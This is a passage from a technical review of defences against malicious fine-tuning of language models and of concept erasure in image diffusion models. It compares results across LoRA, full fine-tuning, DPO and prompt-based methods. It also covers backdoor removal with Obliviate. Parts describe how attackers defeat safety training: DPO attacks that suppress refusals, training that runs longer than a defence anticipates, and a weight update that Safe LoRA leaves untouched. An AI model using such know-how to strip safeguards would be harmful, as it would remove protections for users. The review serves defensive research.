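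Default settings may put defences designed for weaker attacks at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore tuned Booster and a version of TAR against a weakened LoRA attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Against this attack, tuned Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but Llama-3-8B's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Tuned TAR cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version still scored at least 0.82.

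Tuned defences could therefore help a hosted service, which can limit the number of training steps and filter out most harmful data, but they offer little protection for open weights. This part of the study used only LoRA, so it is unknown whether the tuned settings would also help against a weak attack with full fine-tuning.

Hossain and colleagues also attacked defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other groups had released. CRL did not change the average score under malicious attacks, but after training on harmless book passages the CRL model scored 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. CRL may therefore help honest developers more than it hinders attackers. The TAR model's worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was only about 18%, compared with the undefended model's 45%. Eight points of that loss came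 from answers in the wrong format.

These averages cover both full fine-tuning and LoRA attacks. They show that no defence withstood the whole set of attacks, but not whether any worked better against one method than the other.

### PATCHER under full fine-tuning and LoRA

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* compares defences across fine-tuning methods. It argues that earlier pre-release defences mostly assume the small, constrained weight changes of PEFT, and it proposes PATCHER to defend against full fine-tuning.

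PATCHER alternates between two stages. In the attack stage, it fully fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total weight change, δ. In the defence stage, it trains the model on safe answers for 1,000 steps with the loss

L = αL_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L_safe(θ)

where α is 0.5. The first term is low only if the model would still give safe answers after the attack's weight change. The whole cycle runs 15 times. Because PATCHER uses the same δ for 1,000 updates, it can afford longer simulated attacks than a method that needs a new attack for every update. Even so, it took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training.

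The main tests used full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001 on the mixture of harmful examples and school mathematics described earlier. Other tests changed the learning rate or used LoRA. The table shows attack success on Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over three sets of requests. Ordinary safety training is the undefended baseline.

| Attack | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster | PATCHER |
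|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, rate 0.00001 | 51.1% | 64.3% | 54.9% | 20.9% |
| Full fine-tuning, rate 0.00005 | 79.9% | 68.3% | 82.4% | 64.4% |
| LoRA rank 32, rate 0.00001 | 1.3% | 16.5% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| LoRA rank 32, rate 0.00005 | 67.5% | 78.7% | 62.7% | 61.0% |
| LoRA rank 128, rate 0.00001 | 8.9% | 51.0% | 12.0% | 10.3% |
| LoRA rank 128, rate 0.00005 | 73.9% | 80.9% | 74.2% | 63.3% |

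PATCHER lowered attack success by 30 points in the main test. At the higher learning rate, the reduction was only 15.5 points under full fine-tuning, 10.6 under LoRA at rank 128 and 6.5 under LoRA at rank 32. At the lower learning rate, LoRA did so little harm to the undefended model that there was almost nothing to prevent. Much of the drop in PATCHER's benefit therefore comes from the learning rate, and some from the switch to LoRA.

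This is probably because PATCHER's simulated attacks also used full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00001, so the main test closely matched the attack the model had trained against. The paper suggests using higher learning rates in the simulated attacks. Adding LoRA attacks to the simulation would similarly address the other mismatch, but nobody has tested either change.

The size of PATCHER's benefit also depends on the judge. In the main test, PATCHER prevented nearly 60% of the attacks that succeeded against the undefended model, according to the original judge. Under the four other judges, it prevented only about a quarter, and attack success with PATCHER was 10.2% to 16.9%. PATCHER still did best under every judge.

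Vaccine left the model more harmful than ordinary safety training did in five of the six conditions. This may be because Vaccine made the model easier to train in general, on harmful examples as well as harmless ones. After LoRA training at rank 32 and the lower learning rate, the Vaccine model solved 29.1% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 16.0% for the undefended model. Booster may have made the model harder to train. The Booster model solved only 8.0% of the problems at the same settings and 2.4% at the higher learning rate, so an honest developer using LoRA would get a much worse mathematics model.

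Changing the objective weakened PATCHER more than changing to LoRA did. In one test, the attacker first used DPO to train the model to prefer harmful answers to its own refusals, then switched to SFT. At one setting of DPO's constant β, attack success was 44.6% with PATCHER and 46.8% without it. At another, it was 42.1% with PATCHER and 40.7% without it. PATCHER's simulated attacks only train the model to imitate harmful answers, whereas DPO also directly lowers the probability of refusals, which fell sharply after about 500 steps of the DPO attack. A defence that works against SFT may therefore fail against a preference objective, even when both train the same parameters.

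### Why defences fade under longer training

An attacker who holds the weights can also keep training the model. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested this with six pre-release defences, including Vaccine, Booster and SDD, on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They attacked each defended model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, at three learning rates. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, and the StrongREJECT score rose by an average of 0.372.

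That result alone doesn't show that the defences were useless, because a defended model can become more harmful and still be safer than an undefended one. Comparing the two is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended model's score. But a defence called VAA kept harmfulness low on the Zephyr model at every checkpoint, and in several runs harmfulness rose only as general ability fell, which would leave an attacker with a less useful model.

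Zloczower and colleagues trace the problem to the limited attacker that each of the fifteen defences they reviewed assumes. After a model is released, nothing keeps its weights in the region where the protection works. Vaccine prepares the model for disturbances up to a certain size, and Booster and TAR prepare it for a simulated attack of a certain length. RepNoise pushes the model's internal representations of harmful answers towards random noise, but later training can rebuild them. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so that undoing this habit should also damage its ability to follow instructions, but further training can break that link too.

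The analysis behind PATCHER gives a mathematical form of this argument for simulated attacks. The defender wants the gradient that would make the model safest after the real attack, but can only calculate one from a simulated attack. Under the paper's assumptions, the relative error of that gradient is at most about

η[M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train)]

Here T_test is the length of the real attack in steps, T_train is the length of the simulated one, and η is the learning rate. M₋, M₊ and G are constants that describe the shape of the harmful and safe losses. The bound grows with every extra step the attacker takes. It is only an upper limit, so it explains why a defence may fail against a longer attack but does not prove that the defence must fail.

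Lengthening PATCHER's simulated attacks from 50 to 300 steps improved protection considerably, but adding steps beyond 300 helped less. Its advantage over ordinary safety training stayed fairly steady as the real attack ran longer on a dataset of fixed size, but shrank when the attacker had more examples. Zloczower and colleagues did not test PATCHER, so it is unclear whether it would have lasted longer than the other defences on their 9,000 examples.

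Defences can also fail under small changes to the attack. Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier work on RepNoise and TAR in which changing the random seed, training program, learning-rate schedule or dataset overturned the original conclusions. According to a review cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best result from outside testers is several hundred.

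### Defences during fine-tuning

Lisa changes the training procedure by alternating between the customer's data and a set of safety examples. In each phase it minimises

L(θ) + (ρ/2)‖θ − θ_prev‖²

where L is the loss on the current data and θ_prev is the set of weights at the end of the previous phase. The penalty limits how far each phase can move the model, so the customer's data can't undo the safety training in one long run. Nothing in this procedure depends on LoRA. A provider could apply it to all the weights, or to the trained vectors in a soft prompt.

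SaLoRA changes the LoRA update itself. Leaving out the usual scaling factor, the adapted matrix is

W = W₀ + (I − UUᵀ)BA

The columns of U are the main directions of the layer's output when the model reads harmful prompts. The factor I − UUᵀ stays fixed while training changes A and B, and it removes anything that the LoRA update would add in those directions. For a given input, training therefore doesn't change the layer's output in those directions. However, training can still change the layer's input, because earlier layers have their own updates.

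Li and colleagues tested both methods with LoRA on small models. For Lisa, they mixed 200 harmful examples into 2,000 training examples from SST-2, a film-review dataset. Lisa reduced the share of requests that got harmful responses after fine-tuning from 89.0% to 78.5% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 90.0% to 77.5% on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

They report that Lisa did not reduce task accuracy, but the Llama model's accuracy was close to chance with or without it. On a task with two possible answers, the model scored 53.0% without Lisa and 55.4% with it. This experiment therefore doesn't show whether Lisa lets a model learn a task properly.

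Models fine-tuned with SaLoRA refused nearly all harmful requests when the training data was harmless, but complied with most of them when some of it was harmful. After training on 5,000 harmless Alpaca examples, the Llama model refused 99% of harmful requests with SaLoRA and 95% with ordinary LoRA, compared with 82% before fine-tuning. The Qwen model refused 99% with either method. When 5% of the training examples were harmful, SaLoRA lowered compliance from 96% to 84% on Llama and from 94% to 88% on Qwen. With only 100 test requests, the Qwen difference could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues conclude that SaLoRA is better suited to ordinary fine-tuning than to defending against a deliberate attack.

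Obliviate defends against a different threat: backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave as an attacker wants. While the developer fine-tunes the model, Obliviate amplifies the activity of certain neurons and regularises the model's attention. Li and colleagues applied it to backdoored versions of RoBERTa-base, a small language model, and fine-tuned them for classification with either bottleneck adapters or LoRA. Without the defence, the backdoors worked at least 99.7% of the time. The table shows how often the backdoors still worked with Obliviate.

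| Backdoor and task | Bottleneck adapters | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| POR, film reviews | 4.0% | 10.3% |
| POR, news topics | 43.3% | 100.0% |
| NeuBA, film reviews | 14.2% | 79.1% |
| NeuBA, news topics | 5.7% | 41.4% |

Obliviate was more effective with adapters than with LoRA in all four cases, and in one case it had no effect with LoRA. A developer who read only the adapter results would therefore badly overestimate how well it protects LoRA users. The results show that a defence's effectiveness can depend heavily on the fine-tuning method, even when both methods freeze the original weights. They are not direct evidence about refusals, because the models tested were classifiers.

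### Repairing the model afterwards

Safe LoRA corrects a LoRA update after training. It needs the weights of two earlier models: the safety-aligned model and the base model from which the developer made it. For each adapted matrix, the difference between them is

V = W_aligned − W_base

Safe LoRA treats the directions in V as safe. Let P be the matrix that projects onto these directions. For an orthogonal projection, P = UUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length one that span them. If ΔW is the LoRA update, the rule is

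replace ΔW with PΔW if cos(ΔW, PΔW) < τ

and otherwise leave it alone. The cosine measures how similar the update is to its own projection. For an orthogonal projection it equals ‖PΔW‖/‖ΔW‖, the share of the update's length that lies in the safe directions. With a threshold τ of 0.5, the default in the released software, Safe LoRA therefore corrects a layer when less than a quarter of the update's squared length lies in those directions. A higher threshold corrects more layers.

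The method needs no extra training and no safety data, but it can leave harmful updates in place. The projection keeps changes along the lines that count as safe, whether they point forwards or backwards. The update ΔW = −V lies entirely along those lines, so an orthogonal projection would leave it unchanged, even though it would undo the safety training completely. V also contains everything else the model learned between the two versions, such as how to follow instructions.

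Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured how much Safe LoRA reduces accuracy. For each model and dataset, they compared the most accurate ordinary LoRA version with two Safe LoRA versions, the least harmful and the most accurate.

| Model and training data | Version | Accuracy | Harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | Before fine-tuning | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| | LoRA | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| | Safe LoRA, safest | 49.7% | 2.5% |
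| | Safe LoRA, most accurate | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-8B, Science10k | Before fine-tuning | 23.7% | 6.8% |
| | LoRA | 77.7% | 5.7% |
| | Safe LoRA, safest | 67.8% | 6.6% |
| | Safe LoRA, most accurate | 75.9% | 9.7% |

On Llama-8B, the safest version of Safe LoRA lost most of what it had learned about mathematics. The most accurate version was a much better compromise, since it more than halved the harmfulness rate and lost less than a percentage point of accuracy. On Qwen-8B, both versions were less accurate than ordinary LoRA and had higher harmfulness rates. With 1,840 test requests, the safest version's increase in harmfulness is small enough to be chance, but the most accurate version's increase from 5.7% to 9.7% is not.

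When both versions were chosen for accuracy, Safe LoRA had a lower harmfulness rate than LoRA in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, and a higher rate in the other five. Comparing the safest Safe LoRA version with the most accurate LoRA version is biased towards Safe LoRA, because only the Safe LoRA version was chosen for safety. Some of the largest improvements were on ARC, where the judge often labelled single-letter answers as unsafe, so part of the improvement there probably reflects more coherent answers. Safe LoRA is worth trying on a new model, but only if the model is tested for safety afterwards.

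Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, replaced this all-or-nothing correction with a gradual one. Their method finds the main directions of V on both the input and the output side of each matrix. It splits the LoRA update into a part that lies in both sets of directions, two parts that lie in only one set, and a part that lies in neither. The first part stays as it is. Each of the others shrinks by a factor of

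1/(1 + E/E_ref)

where E is the squared size of that part and E_ref is the squared size of the fully aligned part plus 5% of the total.

Suppose the fully aligned part has 10% of the update's squared size and the part outside both sets has 50%. E_ref is then 15% of the total, so the outside part shrinks to 1/(1 + 0.50/0.15), or about 23% of its original length. Finally, the method approximates the result with an update of the original rank, so the corrected adapter has the same form as the original.

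Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained two models with LoRA on 19,000 harmless instruction-following examples and 1,000 harmful ones. The table also includes RESTA, which adds a "safety vector" to the weights after fine-tuning. Utility is the average score on IFEval, an instruction-following test.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B: utility | Llama-3.2-3B: attack success | Gemma-3-4B: utility | Gemma-3-4B: attack success |
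|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 73.6% | 2.7% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| LoRA | 83.0% | 60.6% | 84.4% | 48.9% |
| SaLoRA | 81.6% | 40.6% | 85.0% | 54.6% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9% | 62.1% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| RESTA | 66.5% | 5.2% | 63.6% | 6.5% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2% | 1.7% | 85.8% | 1.4% |

CSULoRA did best on both models. Safe LoRA almost fully repaired Gemma but did nothing for Llama, which again shows how much its effect depends on the starting model. Its effect also depends on the threshold, since at 0.35 it corrected very few layers and made almost no difference.

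These results probably show CSULoRA at its best. The researchers used one random seed and ran the competing methods at default settings. They also counted any response without a recognised refusal phrase as a successful attack, so the figures measure refusals more than harmfulness. LoRA changed only the attention matrices, and in the experiments of Lee and colleagues, models attacked in this way were easier to repair than models whose feed-forward matrices were also changed.

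Antidote removes weights instead of correcting the update. It scores each weight by its importance when the model processes harmful examples and sets the highest-scoring ones to zero. Because it works on the finished model, it doesn't depend on how the fine-tuning was done. A different, later defence called AntiDote trains a model before release against simulated LoRA attacks.

The simplest repair is to merge the fine-tuned model with the original. A weighted average gives

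W = (1 − λ)(W₀ + ΔW) + λW₀ = W₀ + (1 − λ)ΔW

so merging just scales down the fine-tuning update. For LoRA, this is the same as lowering the constant α after training. Because it shrinks useful and harmful changes by the same proportion, it can help only if refusals return before the model loses the new task. A more selective method, SafeMERGE, merges only the layers that deviate most from safe behaviour.

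### Which defences fit which methods

The table shows where each defence can act. "In principle" means that the mathematics allows it, not that anyone in these studies tested it.

| Defence | Who must apply it | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Booster, TAR, PATCHER | Original developer | Yes, through the released weights | Yes, through the released weights | In principle, but the simulated attacks don't train prompts |
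| Lisa | Whoever runs the fine-tuning | In principle, on all weights | Yes | In principle, on the trained vectors |
| SaLoRA | Whoever runs the fine-tuning | No, it is part of the LoRA update | Yes | No, there is no LoRA update |
| Safe LoRA | Whoever holds the fine-tuned model and both earlier models | In principle, on the full weight change | Yes | No, the weight change is zero |
| CSULoRA | As for Safe LoRA | Only without its final low-rank step | Yes | No, the weight change is zero |
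| Antidote | Whoever holds the fine-tuned model | Yes | Yes, after merging the update into the weights | In principle, by pruning the original weights |
| Merging with the original | Whoever holds both models | Yes | Yes, by scaling the update down | No, the weights are already the original ones |

Prompt-based fine-tuning has the fewest defences available. Safe LoRA projects weight updates and merging averages weights, so neither helps if a developer has trained only a soft prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged. Deleting the prompt restores the original model exactly, but also removes everything learned in fine-tuning. Antidote could still prune the original weights that produce harmful answers. Among the pre-release defences, Vaccine comes closest to covering trained prompts, because it perturbs the model's internal embeddings, which a soft prompt also changes.

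Most defence experiments use a single fine-tuning method, usually LoRA. Zloczower and colleagues attacked only with LoRA, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues repaired only LoRA updates, and PATCHER's main tests used only full fine-tuning. None of the studies described here attacked a defended model with prompt-tuning, P-tuning or prefix-tuning. The closest test is TamperBench's embedding attack.

Several defences are worth testing for an honest developer who uses LoRA on mostly harmless data, and CSULoRA has the best published results. A hosted service can add Lisa or a tuned pre-release defence and limit how long customers train. None of the tested defences reliably protects open weights against an attacker who can choose the fine-tuning method, the objective and the length of training.

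## How do fine-tuning methods affect harmful output from diffusion models?

Text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX produce an image for every prompt and can't decline in words as a chat model can, so developers try to make them unable to draw harmful content. Later fine-tuning can restore that ability. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reported that suppressed concepts reappear even when the new training images are harmless.

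### From prompt to picture

The text encoder, usually a ready-made network called CLIP, converts the prompt into a list of vectors. The denoising network starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture emerges. Its cross-attention layers connect the picture to the prompt by computing queries from the picture and keys and values from the prompt vectors. The network works on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

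To train the denoising network, the developer takes the latent z₀ of a captioned picture and mixes in random noise ε:

z_t = α_t z₀ + σ_t ε

Here α_t and σ_t set the proportions of picture and noise at time t. The network ε_θ receives the noisy latent and the caption c, and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error:

L = ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

Fine-tuning usually minimises the same loss on new pictures. Like the SFT loss for language models, it has no term for safety.

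When generating a picture, the software makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt ∅, then exaggerates the difference between them. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this step, called classifier-free guidance. The network removes noise according to

ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) + ω[ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)]

A larger ω makes the picture follow the prompt more closely.

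### Concept erasure and how it differs from refusal

Concept erasure means editing or retraining an image model so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) does this by turning guidance around. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) treats it as the typical example of erasure by fine-tuning. For a prompt c that names the unwanted concept, ESD trains the network to predict

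ε₀(z_t, t, ∅) − λ[ε₀(z_t, t, c) − ε₀(z_t, t, ∅)]

where ε₀ is the frozen original network and λ is a positive constant. The bracket is the direction in which the concept's name would normally pull the picture, and the minus sign reverses it.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training steps. It directly calculates new key and value matrices for the cross-attention layers, so that the erased name has the same effect as a broader or blank term. *Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of mapping a celebrity's name to "a person".

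A refusal stops a language model from using harmful knowledge that it still has. Erasure aims to remove the knowledge, but it may not succeed. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) erased ten kinds of object and three art styles, then searched for inputs that would bring them back. With ordinary prompts, a classifier recognised the erased concept in 4.4% of pictures after UCE and 1.0% after a version of ESD. With inputs optimised to recover the concept, the rates rose to 71.2% and 31.8%. After a harsher method, which directly trains the model to be bad at drawing the concept, the rate with optimised inputs was 0.6%, but only 52.2% of pictures of unrelated concepts were recognisable, compared with 75.0% after UCE.

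Lu and colleagues conclude that ESD and UCE mostly steer the model away from a concept that it can still draw. These erasures are therefore more like refusals than their purpose suggests, which makes it less surprising that harmless fine-tuning can undo them.

Some image generators also have a filter outside the model. *HOSE* (2026) describes the Safety Checker, which scans finished pictures and replaces those it classifies as unsafe with black or placeholder images. Fine-tuning doesn't change this filter, but the filter makes unsafe pictures harder to count.

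### What each fine-tuning method trains

| Method | What training changes |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All weights of the denoising network, and sometimes the text encoder |
| DreamBooth | Usually the denoising network, so that a rare word comes to mean one particular subject |
| Textual inversion | Only the vector for one new word |
| Custom Diffusion | A new word's vector and a small part of the cross-attention layers |
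| LoRA | Low-rank additions to attention matrices in the denoising network, the text encoder or both |
| DoRA | The same kind of addition, with the length of each weight column trained separately |

DreamBooth specifies the training data more than which parameters to train. The user supplies a few pictures of one dog, for example, with the caption "a photo of sks dog", where "sks" is a rare word that stands for that dog. The user can then train all the weights or use LoRA, so a comparison of "DreamBooth" with "LoRA" may be comparing two sets of trainable parameters on the same task.

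Textual inversion is the closest counterpart to prompt-tuning, because every original weight stays frozen. But unlike a soft prompt, which precedes everything a user types, the new word in textual inversion affects only prompts that contain it.

### Measuring harm in pictures

The most widely used prompt set is Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), which has 4,703 prompts related to hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Some prompts in tests of this kind do not ask for anything harmful. For example, the nudity prompts in one study include a high-fashion portrait of a young woman and a Greek goddess in a white coat. These tests therefore measure how often a model produces unsafe content that the prompt did not request, as well as how often it complies with explicit requests.

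Researchers usually use image classifiers to identify harmful pictures. NudeNet locates exposed body parts, Q16 labels a picture as appropriate or inappropriate, and LLaVA-Guard, a vision-language model, checks for several kinds of unsafe content. Results depend on the rules researchers apply to the classifiers' output. For example, *Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong et al., 2026) counts a picture as a nudity failure if NudeNet finds an exposed breast, genitals, feet, armpits or belly, so a picture of someone in sandals can count as a failure.

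*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) replaced Q16 with LLaVA-Guard because of evidence that Q16 is unreliable. It compared the combined results of NudeNet and LLaVA-Guard with the majority judgment of three people on 250 pictures. The detectors wrongly flagged 10% of safe pictures and missed 11% of unsafe ones, on average across five categories. They did worst on violence, where they missed 17%. Differences of a few percentage points between two models could therefore come from detector errors.

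Two further measures cover utility. The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the picture, so it is higher when the picture matches the prompt. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½)

Here μ and Σ are the means and covariances of the features that an image-recognition network extracts from the real (r) and generated (g) pictures. A lower FID is better only if the model is supposed to imitate those real pictures. In one experiment, LoRA training on cartoons raised Stable Diffusion's FID from 40 to 71, mainly because the model had learned to draw cartoons while the reference set contained photographs.

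### Does DoRA undo edits most?

In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) edited models, fine-tuned them on unrelated pictures and checked whether the edits survived. They state in the abstract that DoRA reversed edits most strongly and that edits made with UCE survived better than those made with ReFACT, which changes facts and appearances through the text encoder. The detailed results support neither claim for unsafe content.

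To remove unsafe content, they applied UCE to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then fine-tuned the edited model on 1,220 captioned pictures in the style of the Naruto comics. People rated one picture for each of 50 I2P prompts:

| Version | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Blacked out by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| After UCE | 36 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| UCE, then full fine-tuning | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
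| UCE, then LoRA | 31 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| UCE, then DoRA | 42 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

LoRA produced the most unsafe pictures (11) and DoRA the fewest (5). With 50 prompts, this difference could be chance, but it is in the opposite direction from the abstract's claim.

Counting the blacked-out pictures as unsafe changes the result further. He and colleagues treat the disappearance of these pictures as a sign that the filter was failing to trigger when it should. However, the filter still blacked out ten pictures from each of the models given full fine-tuning or DoRA without the UCE edit, so it could recognise unsafe content in the new style. With the blacked-out pictures included, the total was 18 for the original model and 9 after UCE. Fine-tuning the edited model then brought the total to 8 with full fine-tuning, 15 with LoRA and 5 with DoRA, so only LoRA undid the edit on this count.

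DoRA weakened some other edits more than LoRA did. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, ReFACT edits, which can make a model draw a lemon when the prompt says "lime", scored about 84% for effectiveness after LoRA, averaged over three ranks, and 78% to 79% after DoRA. On the larger SDXL model, edits to a person's role scored 46% after DoRA and 32% after LoRA, so which method weakens these edits more depends on the model.

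A third test used UCE to balance the sexes in pictures of six professions. Full fine-tuning, LoRA and DoRA each changed the balance score by an average of 0.115, while DreamBooth changed it by 0.057. The researchers generated 30 pictures per profession. If the score is a share of pictures, chance alone would make two independent sets of that size differ by about 0.10 on average. The test therefore gives little reason to rank the methods.

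DreamBooth's apparent advantage may also come from how He and colleagues implemented it. They say they stored the subject in a new word and froze all the model's parameters, which is textual inversion. If so, the model would handle prompts without the new word exactly as it did before fine-tuning, and the edit would survive automatically. They published no counts of unsafe pictures after DreamBooth.

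LoRA and DoRA both freeze the original weights, contrary to the researchers' explanation that DoRA has its supposed effect because it, unlike LoRA, modifies them directly. The optimiser is a more plausible cause, since the DoRA runs used Prodigy, which adjusts its own learning rate and, as the researchers note, can raise it aggressively. The paper is also inconsistent about where LoRA and DoRA were applied. The main text places them in the text encoder, but according to the appendix, the text encoder was frozen.

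The experiment used UCE to remove unsafe content and balance the sexes, and ReFACT to change roles and appearances. UCE may be the more durable editor, but the experiment can't establish this because it didn't test both editors on the same task.

UCE also lost some of its effect on FLUX. Unsafe pictures fell from 11 to 3 out of 50 after the edit, then rose to 7 after fine-tuning. He et al. report only one fine-tuned version of the edited FLUX model, so these figures can't be used to compare fine-tuning methods.

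### SPQR: one score for safety before and after fine-tuning

The SPQR benchmark of Alam and colleagues tests eleven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and some of them on newer models. It combines four scores between 0 and 1:

- Safety (S) is one minus the harmfulness rate before fine-tuning.
- Prompt adherence (P) is the CLIP score divided by that of the unmodified Stable Diffusion 3.
- Quality (Q) is the FID, reversed and rescaled so that the best method scores almost 1 and the worst almost 0.
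- Robustness (R) falls as fine-tuning makes the model more harmful.

The overall score is their harmonic mean:

SPQR = 4 / (1/S + 1/P + 1/Q + 1/R)

The SPQR score is the harmonic mean of four parts, so it stays low if any one part is low. The erasure method AdvUnlearn, for example, scored 0.894, 0.953, 0.780 and 0.159 on the four parts. The ordinary average of these is 0.70, but the SPQR score is 0.41.

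The benchmark uses three kinds of harmless data. The general data are about 5,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO collection. The multilingual data pair such photographs with captions in Arabic, French, Spanish or Hindi, and the specialised data contain artistic or medical images. The main results use full fine-tuning. The table shows seven of the eleven methods after training on the general data, and a three-part score calculated from the published values without robustness.

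| Erasure method | Safety | Score without robustness | Robustness | SPQR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.980 | 0.956 |
| UCE | 0.926 | 0.940 | 0.942 | 0.940 |
| ESD | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.684 | 0.866 |
| SPM | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.684 | 0.865 |
| MACE | 0.996 | 0.929 | 0.657 | 0.842 |
| SalUn | 0.998 | 0.840 | 0.726 | 0.809 |
| STEREO | 0.992 | 0.939 | 0.383 | 0.689 |

SalUn was the safest of the eleven methods before fine-tuning but came sixth overall, partly because its images were worse. The effect of fine-tuning is clearest among the others. Without robustness, six of the seven methods score between 0.929 and 0.950, and ESD is narrowly first. With robustness, they range from 0.689 to 0.956, and RECE, which builds on UCE, is first.

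The ranking also changes with the data. STEREO came seventh after general training but third after specialised training. UCE's robustness fell from 0.942 with English captions to an average of 0.571 with the other languages. Robustness also depended on the harmful prompts used for testing. After the same general training, UCE's robustness was 0.942 on one prompt set, 0.670 on I2P and 0.384 on a set of adversarial prompts.

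The robustness values need care, because they cannot come from the published formula,

R = 1 / (1 + exp(Δh))

where Δh is the rise in the harmfulness rate. This gives 0.5, not 1, when fine-tuning changes nothing. SalUn's harmfulness rate started at 0.2%, so it could fall by at most 0.2 percentage points, and its robustness could not exceed 0.55. The published value is 0.726 after full fine-tuning and 1.000 after LoRA. The scores may still order the methods correctly, but nobody can convert them back into harmfulness rates.

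### LoRA against full fine-tuning in SPQR

Alam and colleagues repeated the general test with LoRA and with training only the cross-attention layers. Six of the eleven erasure methods were more robust under LoRA than under full fine-tuning, sometimes by a wide margin. STEREO's score, for example, rose from 0.383 to 0.923. Four were less robust, including UCE, which fell from 0.942 to 0.819, and SPM, which fell from 0.684 to 0.571. RECE scored 0.980 under both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

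The researchers attribute LoRA's milder effect to its small, confined updates, but a simpler explanation is that the LoRA models had much less training. The LoRA runs lasted one to three epochs, while the full fine-tuning runs lasted 10 to 20. Both used a learning rate of 0.0001, which probably changed the weights more slowly at first with LoRA. The researchers did not check whether the models had learned the new data equally well.

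The lower scores for UCE and SPM are harder to dismiss, because LoRA did more damage despite shorter training. UCE edits the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, and the LoRA runs trained additions to the same kinds of matrices. Training only the cross-attention layers also left UCE less robust (0.786) than training everything. Fine-tuning may undo an edit faster when its changes are concentrated in the edited layers.

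Higher LoRA ranks reduced robustness more in every case that Alam and colleagues tested. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, UCE's robustness fell from 0.923 at rank 4 to 0.671 at rank 16, and ESD's fell from 0.981 to 0.867. At rank 16, LoRA still reduced ESD's robustness less than full fine-tuning did, but it reduced UCE's much more.

Suriyakumar and colleagues found a different pattern with UCE. After they erased celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, LoRA training on other celebrities brought back none of the erased ones, while full fine-tuning brought back a few. Training only the cross-attention layers had about the same small effect as full fine-tuning. The two studies may not conflict, because names are easier for UCE to erase than nudity or violence, which can appear without any particular word in the prompt. Together, the studies show that LoRA is not consistently safer or less safe after UCE.

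### The closest thing to a matched comparison

Li and colleagues held more conditions fixed when they compared their proposed defence, SHACE, with earlier methods, including another defence called ResAlign. They erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fine-tuned each erased model on the same four pictures of a dog for 200 steps. The table shows the share of test prompts that produced nudity, under the broad NudeNet rule, for the five ordinary erasure methods.

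| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% | 50% | 57% | 34% |
| UCE | 28% | 54% | 53% | 58% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 52% | 83% | 70% | 81% |
| SPM | 44% | 58% | 52% | 60% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 25% | 17% |
| Average | 34% | 55% | 51% | 50% |

The three fine-tuning methods did almost the same damage on average, but which one did the most depended on the erasure method. It was LoRA for ESD, Custom Diffusion for UCE and SPM, and DreamBooth for the other two. Custom Diffusion even lowered the rate of harmful output for ESD by ten percentage points. The choice of erasure method mattered much more than the choice of fine-tuning method, since the rates after fine-tuning ranged from 17% to 83%.

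This comparison is still only partly matched, because the models were trained for the same number of steps but may not have learned the same amount. The table also gives a single figure for each combination, with no repeated runs. The broad nudity rule may inflate all the rates.

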